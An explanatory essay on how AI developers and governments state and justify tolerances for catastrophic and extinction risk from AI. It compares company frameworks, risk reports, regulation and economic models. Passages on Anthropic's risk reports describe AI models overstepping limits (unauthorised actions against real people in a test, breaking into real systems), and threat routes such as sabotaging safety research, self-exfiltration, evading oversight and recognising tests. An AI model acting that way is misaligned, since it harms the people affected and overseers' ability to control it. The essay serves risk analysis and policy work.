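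Multiplying average rates can also give the wrong answer when the steps aren't independent. People skilled enough to get past the safeguards are probably better than average at carrying out the attack, so the real risk would be higher than the multiplied estimate. Touzet and colleagues say published estimates tend to neglect such connections. They also criticise companies for reporting a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities as if it measured risk. In the blackout example, a score might help estimate how often an attempt leads to a working attack, but it doesn't measure how many people try or how much damage they do.

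Developers' risk models often use words where an engineer would use numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in a chain of claims about misaligned models, calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It calls safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If these phrases mean 1% and 60%, the remaining risk is up to 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5% instead, the risk is up to 2%.

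Anthropic supports the first claim with four separate arguments, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of backup. But the company acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the arguments at once.

Direct estimates vary widely, from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction to Yampolskiy's 99.99% for doom. Nobody has a track record on such events that would show whose judgement to trust. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the AI debate with the Challenger disaster and notes that the Shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities.

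The possibility that an argument is wrong changes a 5% risk estimate proportionally much less than an estimate of one in a billion. If the reasoning behind the 5% estimate has a 10% chance of being worthless, the risk is still at least 4.5%. Very high estimates are as sensitive to such errors as very low ones. If there is a 10% chance that Yampolskiy's reasoning is wrong, and a 50% chance of disaster in that case, his 99.99% estimate falls to about 95%, and humanity's chance of survival rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20.

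## The risk tolerances that AI developers and governments now state

The American limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years is a risk threshold, because it sets the highest acceptable probability of a specific harm. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which specify the abilities that make extra safeguards necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, calls for protections once a model can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A risk threshold for the same danger might prohibit releasing a model that would raise the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.

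Testers can check the capability threshold by seeing what people manage to do with the model's help. To check the risk threshold, they would also need to know how many people want to carry out an attack, how many would fail without AI, and how often the safeguards would stop them.

Governments have let companies choose how to define their risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that the text allowed companies to define these by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. The EU's AI Act has a cruder threshold, the amount of computing used in training, which Koessler and colleagues consider useful only for identifying models that need a closer look.

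### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Nobody can judge from a capability threshold alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to set a risk threshold first and derive the capability threshold from it. The company models how a capability could lead to harm, finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back below it. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on the capability threshold, which is easier to test. American nuclear regulators similarly use limits on core damage in place of limits on a neighbour's risk of death.

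Here is how it might work, with invented numbers. A company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. It thinks 20 groups a year attempt one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and that its safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting any help. If the model multiplies a group's chance of success by *m*, the added risk is

20 × 0.1 × 0.00001 × (*m* − 1)

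This stays within the limit as long as *m* is at most 51. Without the safeguards, *m* could be at most 6. The company would then look for a test that shows when a model is approaching a fiftyfold increase.

But if each group's chance of success without AI is 1 in 10,000, the highest permissible *m* is 6 even with the safeguards in place. Nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten, which is Koessler and colleagues' main worry about their own proposal. They also warn that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. So they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates become more reliable.

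They still see good reasons to have a risk threshold. A company that has written down its limit can't so easily decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the estimated risk is acceptable. A limit on risk also leaves the company free to replace today's safeguards with better ones. The weakness of the compromise is that a threshold that only informs a decision is very hard to violate.

### What the companies' frameworks put numbers on

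Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and still listed the July version as current in December. For each company, the table gives the date of the version it describes.

| Company and version | What triggers stricter measures | What it gives numbers for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Listed dangerous capabilities | The cost and speed of AI research |
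| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | The size of a severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | Nothing about the probability of harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Nothing about the probability of harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on tests | The share of bad answers in those tests |

None of the five sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no numerical limit on its probability.

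Anthropic is most precise about AI systems that do AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. The company revised this definition in July after considering a case in which AI tools sped up research while other factors slowed it down. If the overall pace stayed the same, the threshold would not be crossed. The safety standard is qualitative, however. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that no user will become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

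The company xAI set numerical acceptance criteria. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and lie in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. These figures are easy to check, but they are only failure rates in tests. If each rewording of a restricted question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 60 versions would have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

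### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and rates the risk of catastrophe in words. The first was a trial run in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

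In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk had risen but was still rated "very low", and readers couldn't tell whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5, which had described the risk as "low" where the main text had "very low". Someone would probably have noticed the mismatch sooner if the two passages had given 1% and 0.01%. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" when it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, but raised the rating to "low" three weeks later (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.1 got the same rating in September.

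Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty alone can raise a risk estimate considerably. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but allows a 5% chance that it has misjudged its models and the true figure is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate is about 1 in 1,700. If the incidents raise that 5% to 20%, the estimate becomes about 1 in 480, even though the models have not changed.

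Other fields have tried to define such words numerically. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. Neither scale was designed for the risk of human extinction. Anthropic doesn't specify what probability "low" means or what period it covers. The table shows what a few readings of "low" would imply if each rating covered six months and the catastrophe killed everyone.

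| If "low" means this chance in six months | Chance over five years | Yearly risk to each person | Against HSE's limits for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 1 in 50 | 200 times too high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 500 | 20 times too high |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 50,000 | Tolerable |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001% | 1 in 5 million | Broadly acceptable |

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the August 2026 report, describes the reasoning behind the rating. The company considered eight routes to disaster, such as a model secretly sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then sorted misalignment into the kind it has already seen, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The risk from each depends on how likely the misalignment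 is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

Most of these factors are rated in words, but according to the guide, there is no rating for how much harm would follow from unknown misalignment that affects everything. If "very unlikely" again means 1% and "somewhat likely" 60%, there is a 0.4% chance that such misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 250 if this always leads to catastrophe, or 1 in 25,000 if it does so one time in 100, and either could be called "low".

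The guide also finds that many of the other claims depend on the claim that the models probably can't evade oversight without leaving evidence. If that is wrong, a lack of evidence of sabotage means much less. The guide describes the argument about other routes to disaster as unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of them all. When the report came out, Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

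### What outside reviewers made of the ratings

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explained that "very low but not negligible" meant the models posed no "significant risk" of contributing significantly to a later catastrophe, but "significant", like "negligible", is undefined.

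The February 2026 report also rated the risk from models that automate research "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found significant problems with the reasoning and concluded that the report didn't adequately support the rating. By September, Anthropic was calling this risk "low" as well.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A model can reach a worrying level of capability while the risk remains low, so a company needs to report both.

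The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers may see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR also saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

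### Safety cases

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also began to require one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Separate reviews make sense because an argument that a model is safe in a sealed research environment may not hold once thousands of employees have given it access to their files.

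*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the arguments that safety cases for AI usually rely on. A developer can argue that the model can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. In its policy, Anthropic likewise expects an early safety case about sabotage to depend heavily on what models can't do, and later ones to need evidence about monitoring and the model's honesty.

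A safety case has to show that the risk is below some level. An engineer who writes one for a reactor can use the regulator's figures. Without such a figure, an AI developer can show only that the risk is "low" or "acceptable", and an inspector who disagrees can't point to a limit that the risk exceeds.

### Marginal risk

Some companies judge a model partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. This is reasonable for misuse, because withdrawing a model may protect nobody if a terrorist can already get the same help from a competitor's model.

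This reasoning causes trouble when every company uses it. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models that together create a 5% chance of a biological catastrophe. If either company withdraws its model, terrorists will use the other one and the chance will still be 5%. The marginal risk of each model is therefore zero, even though the two together cause the whole 5%.

Small additions to risk also build up over many releases, and faster when several companies release models. Suppose five developers each promise that no new model will add more than 0.1 percentage points to the existing yearly risk. If each releases four models a year, all at the limit, together they raise the yearly risk by two percentage points every year, or ten over five years, without breaking their promises.

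The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a badly aligned model is dangerous regardless of what other models are available. If two such models each have an independent 1% risk of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and withdrawing one model cuts that to 1%.

Anthropic's current policy shows how competition can affect a company's limits. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its strictest standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

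Anthropic promises to delay development, if necessary, when it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

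The policy partly guards against the loophole. In each risk report, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and must acknowledge when it is significant even if the marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. OpenAI's 2025 framework also included a test of marginal risk. The company could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

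*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Oxford research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about such constraints than to make promises it won't keep. That is probably right for a single company, but it also means that no company's framework can limit the total risk.

### What governments require

Governments could set a limit on total risk, but so far they mostly tell companies to write their own rules. The most demanding of these policies is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that signs it must explain how it decides whether each major risk is acceptable. The company normally defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and it must allow a safety margin.

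The Code requires companies to base these tiers on capabilities and lets them add estimates of risk, so a company can comply without stating an acceptable probability of harm. It must still estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but it may do so in words. Signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". By contrast, Britain's HSE will tolerate a site only if an accident that kills 50 people is expected there no more than once in 5,000 years.

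That severity threshold is far below the one in Anthropic's policy, which uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with California's legal definition in a separate document. Its "low" rating for catastrophic risk therefore doesn't cover everything that counts as a catastrophe under that definition.

The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework. If a developer had promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000, a court could at least examine whether it had done so. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to act "as appropriate", so the law may unintentionally encourage developers to write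 vague frameworks.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and in December six of them agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such standards could require a named executive to approve every release without limiting how much risk that person may approve. An auditor could then confirm that the executive had approved a release, but would have no set limit for judging whether the risk was acceptable.

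### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, mostly because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

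A company that adopted the best practice found in the industry on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. It would have scored only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the rating that includes risk tolerance, so companies have few good examples to copy from their competitors in this area.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings have limits. They scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and another assessor might have judged the same sentence differently. Their criteria come from a framework that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. The framework requires an explicit probability and severity, so a company that deliberately avoids numbers will score badly however carefully it works. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that earned its top score, removing the commitment to keep its own risk acceptable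 whatever others do.

### Why companies avoid numbers

Companies have reasons for preferring words to numbers. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It used to list required safeguards for future models but found such lists "overly rigid". In 2024 it also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, measured in computing power, between its tests and a dangerous capability, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure.

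Established risk management methods also fit general-purpose models poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that safety standards start from a product's intended use. A model that can write poetry, run a laboratory and attack a computer network has no single intended use, and its dangers change when somebody connects it to new tools.

These are good reasons to distrust an estimate of the risk, but much weaker reasons not to state a tolerance. Developers and governments can say what chance of catastrophe would be too high without knowing how likely a model is to cause one. In Pearl Buck's account, Arthur Compton had set his limit at three in a million before he heard the result of the calculation. Ziosi and colleagues likewise follow the established practice in risk management of setting the criteria for acceptable risk before analysing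 the risk.

When a company states a risk tolerance, people will ask how it knows that its risk is below the limit. If it set the limit at 1 in 10,000, it would have to admit that its evidence can't show that the risk is that low. If it chose a limit that its evidence could support, perhaps 1 in 100, it would have to defend that figure to everyone who might be killed.

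## Ways to set and justify a tolerance for advanced AI

A government could set a tolerance by borrowing a limit from another industry, comparing AI with risks people already live with, weighing the danger against the benefits, or asking the people who would bear the risk. These methods give very different answers. This section compares them using one risk, the probability that AI causes human extinction in a given year, counting all the world's AI systems together.

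### Borrowing a limit from another industry

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, bases his tolerance for extinction risk on nuclear power. He supposes that people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). Because extinction would be far worse, he puts the acceptable chance of it at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year. He concludes that today's AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples imply a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

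Both steps are debatable. American regulators allow core damage once in 10,000 years per reactor, a limit 1,000 times looser than Russell's figure for a meltdown. In The New World's account, the meltdown figure is one in a million. Applying the same reasoning to the American limit gives 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year for extinction. The second step is lenient towards AI developers. If a meltdown killed 4,000 people, extinction would have to be two million times less likely to cause no more expected deaths, or 1 in 20 trillion a year using Russell's meltdown figure.

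Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact limit, though. Even a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year is about a thousand times lower than Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade.

A harder objection is that industrial limits, such as aviation's, are based on accident records, and nobody can have such a record for human extinction. Russell's supporters can reply that a developer needs a record to show that its AI meets a limit, but the public can decide how much risk is too much without one. That is only partly right, because regulators also learned from accident records what safety costs. A limit borrowed from another industry reflects that industry's balance of costs and benefits, and people might reasonably accept more risk from a technology that cured cancer than from an airliner.

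Industrial limits also depend on how a product is used, which works poorly for general-purpose models. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues compare such a model to a pencil that could turn into a gun. No theatre would let anyone bring in that pencil. They want safety requirements to rise with a model's capabilities, even if it hasn't been released. This is a good reason not to give a model a loose limit just because its owner uses it to check spelling. The argument doesn't count against a limit on the risk of extinction, which applies whatever the model was being used for.

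### Comparing AI with existing risks

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, though it may be worse in one respect if it is better in another.

The limit for AI depends on what it is compared with. If AI replaces only office workers and ordinary software, its limit is close to zero, because they have almost no chance of causing human extinction. Comparing the world with AI to the world without it allows more risk, because AI may then add as much risk as it removes. Suppose that wars, pandemics and other dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and that AI would halve that chance. AI could then have a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of causing extinction without raising the total risk.

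Both of those inputs are guesses, and a developer has an incentive to guess high. AI could also make the other dangers worse, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. A cautious regulator could therefore give credit only for reductions that have already happened. The limit would start near zero and rise if AI made the world safer.

Russell has also used natural extinction risk as the standard. In December 2025 he gave pre-trial testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be no worse than background risks such as asteroids, and that people would accept close to 1 in 100 million a year. That rate is ten times the asteroid risk quoted in the collider debate.

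If all natural causes count, the limit could be much looser. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, so by the rule of three the natural risk of extinction could be as high as 1 in 100,000 a year. Even that figure may be too low because, as with the colliders, our survival is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

Kent's complaint about the asteroid test, that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, applies here too. The comparison still shows whether the added risk is large. If AI's risk of causing extinction were 1 in 100 million a year, it would take a million years to add up to a 1% chance. But that risk still means 80 expected deaths a year, and AI would need to provide some benefit to justify them.

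### Weighing the risk against the benefit

Let *U* be the welfare that people alive now can expect without AI, and *D* the extra welfare that AI would give them. Let *k* times *U* be the value of everything extinction would destroy, including the future beyond their lifetimes. If only people alive now count, *k* is 1.

Without AI, the total is *kU*. With AI, there is a probability *p* of extinction, which leaves nothing, and a probability 1 − *p* of getting *kU* + *D*. The gamble breaks even when

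(1 − *p*)(*kU* + *D*) = *kU*

so the highest one-time risk worth taking is

*p* = *D*/(*kU* + *D*)

If AI would make present lives 10% better, this risk is 9% when *k* is 1 and about 1 in 10,000 when *k* is 1,000. Spread over a century, those risks are about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million per year.

The formula assumes that future generations get none of the benefit. If AI made all of them a tenth better off too, the gain would be *kD* instead of *D*, *k* would cancel out, and the limit would be 9% however much the future counted. The limit therefore depends heavily on whether humanity could get the same benefits later by a safer route. If it could, hurrying would only bring the benefits sooner, and the present generation would be risking everyone's future for its own sake.

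The economist Charles Jones works out the benefits in more detail in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He begins with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of ending humanity. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is therefore worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1 in 60.

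As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so at some point they should stop running the AI. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, they should run the AI for 40 years, which carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction and makes them 55 times richer if they survive. If each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start.

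In a second version of the model, people take the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest one-time risk worth taking.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

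The figure for unlimited wealth is only 7.1% because that row assumes an average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that any amount of consumption could provide. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise that person's welfare by a sixth. With *k* at 1, the break-even formula then gives a limit of 1 in 7. Jones's figure is half that because ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway.

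Longer lives don't lose value in the same way, so the values in the last column are much higher. Giving more weight to the future lowers the limit towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90% if AI also lets every later generation live longer.

Jones says the model isn't meant to settle whether to shut AI down. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse would want lower limits. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

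A break-even point is also only an upper limit on acceptable risk. People who would accept a 4% risk if they had to should still pay a great deal to make it 3%. Jones values saving a life at about $10 million, so cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years' consumption. He has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, which he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

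### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

The highest figures are in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97% (1 − 40/1,400). He thinks launching it is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease than like Russian roulette.

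The break-even formula gives Bostrom's limit of 97% when *D* is 34 times *U* and *k* is 1. The limit falls to 3.3% if *k* is 1,000 and to about 1 in 29,000 if *k* is a million. The limit also depends on how people value distant years. If they discount each year by 3%, Bostrom's assumptions give a limit of 44%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% without discounting.

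Most of the paper is about how long to wait before launching, rather than whether to launch now or never. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety research cuts that chance by a fifth. In Bostrom's basic model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. With those numbers, the best choice is to wait three years, until the risk is about 10%. After that, another year of waiting would lead to more deaths than the research would prevent.

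But the 2.5% comes from assuming that everyone has the same constant risk of death. Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8% of humanity a year. At that rate it would be worth waiting eight years, until the risk was about 3%. Bostrom accepts that if doctors found another way to slow ageing, it would be worth waiting longer still.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that in many cases developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of general intelligence, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers would learn fastest during that pause because they could study the actual system. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom told another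 reader that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. He says in the forum version that he had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations but left that out.

That omission matters more than any of the detailed assumptions. The 97% figure gives no weight to anyone who would have lived later, and a policy that is best for people alive now could be terrible for all of them.

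### Asking the people at risk

None of these calculations requires the consent of the people at risk. Russell also argues that nobody has the right to risk human extinction "without asking us". It is normally wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death unless they, or a government acting for them, have agreed. An extinction risk affects everybody, so a company can't accept it on its own authority, however good the expected result.

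This is also the weak point in Bostrom's analogy to heart surgery. A heart patient chooses surgery for himself, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people, who wouldn't all choose the same launch date. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

Surveys give some idea of how much risk people would accept. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying has a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. The university says experts' estimates of the risk from AI are at least 4,000 times higher.

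Risk per flight is hard to apply to extinction, but the yearly death toll from flying can be converted into a probability. An extinction risk with 150 expected deaths a year has a yearly probability of about 1 in 53 million. The survey respondents didn't choose that number, however. Someone can expect AI to be as safe as flying without accepting a stated chance that everyone dies, and respondents who think of AI as a chatbot may not have been considering extinction.

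An American poll shows how hard such answers are to interpret. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Perhaps many of the 27% used "likely" loosely, or thought they could do nothing about it. Neither survey result measures how much risk people would accept in exchange for cures or higher incomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that almost nobody would tolerate a one in ten risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle whether people would tolerate a much smaller risk.

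A survey could ask people for the highest yearly risk they would accept, after showing them familiar risks for comparison. Somebody would still have to choose a voting rule. Suppose just over half the public would accept 1 in a million, nine in ten would accept 1 in 100 million, and the rest would accept none. A majority vote would set the limit at 1 in a million, a rule requiring nine in ten to agree would set it at 1 in 100 million, and a rule requiring unanimity would set it at zero.

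Requiring unanimity is too strict, since one person could deny everyone else a treatment they wanted. Governments avoid this problem by deciding for the public, as when they license a reactor. That is weaker than personal consent, and no government represents people in other countries, but it is much better than leaving the decision to the developers. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do so alone. If so, even they haven't freely chosen the risk they are running now.

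### The answers in one unit

The table converts each result to a yearly probability of extinction. It spreads the one-time risks evenly over a century, which is artificial but puts them on the same scale.

| Method | Assumption | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's go or no-go choice | Only people alive now count; success gives 1,400 years of life | 1 in 29 |
| Jones's first model | AI brings 10% growth | 1 in 60 |
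| Break-even formula | Gain of a tenth; *k* is 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| GAMAB | AI halves other risks of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| American core-damage limit | Extinction must be 10 to 100 times rarer | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| Break-even formula | Gain of a tenth; *k* is 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Aviation's yearly deaths | AI may cause as many expected deaths | 1 in 53 million |
| Russell's nuclear comparison | Extinction must be 10 to 100 times rarer | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

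The two highest limits depend on enormous benefits that people couldn't get more safely by waiting. Unlike the others, they cover only whether a gamble is worth taking for someone who chooses it, and such a gamble can still be wrong to impose on someone who refuses. A government could use both kinds of figure, as HSE does with its limits and its duty to reduce risk. It would set a maximum that the public accepts, then require developers to reduce the risk further wherever the cost is reasonable.

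### Sharing out a total

Suppose governments settle on a tolerance of one in a million a year. A developer can't use that figure directly, because it covers every AI system in the world. If there are 10 developers with five systems each, an equal share is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 50, or 2 in 100 million per system per year. If each system stays within its share, the total risk stays within the limit even if the systems' failures are linked.

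Equal shares are simple but inefficient, because most of the danger probably comes from the few most capable systems. An equal share may be impossible for those systems to meet, yet far larger than a weak system needs. If the two most capable systems each got 40% of the total, each would be allowed a risk of 4 in 10 million, and the other 48 would be allowed about 4 in a billion each.

Whoever manages the total also has to keep some of it in reserve, because new developers will enter the market, existing ones will release more systems, and some disasters might involve interactions between systems that no single developer's share covers. The arrangement also fails if anyone important stays outside it. One developer with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would exceed the world's allowance a thousandfold, however careful the others were.

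Extinction would need a total separate from those for lesser disasters. NDTV reports that Russell has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

### Separating the choice from the proof

In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose a two-stage method for turning such limits into a pass-or-fail test. First, a public authority chooses the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Then a statistical test calculates an upper limit on the system's real failure rate, and the system passes only if that limit is no higher than δ.

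The authority has to choose δ openly and in advance, by a process it can defend to the people affected. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel. Anyone who doubts the certificate can repeat the test.

Their main example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The test works roughly like this:

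1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly, and make many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare.
2. For each copy, record how confident the network is in its most favoured wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. If they do, use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

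The bell curve lets a tester estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the sample. On small networks where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were within 1% of it. But this doesn't show that the curve is accurate for failures as rare as one in a billion, where a slight error in its shape could make the estimate far too high or too low.

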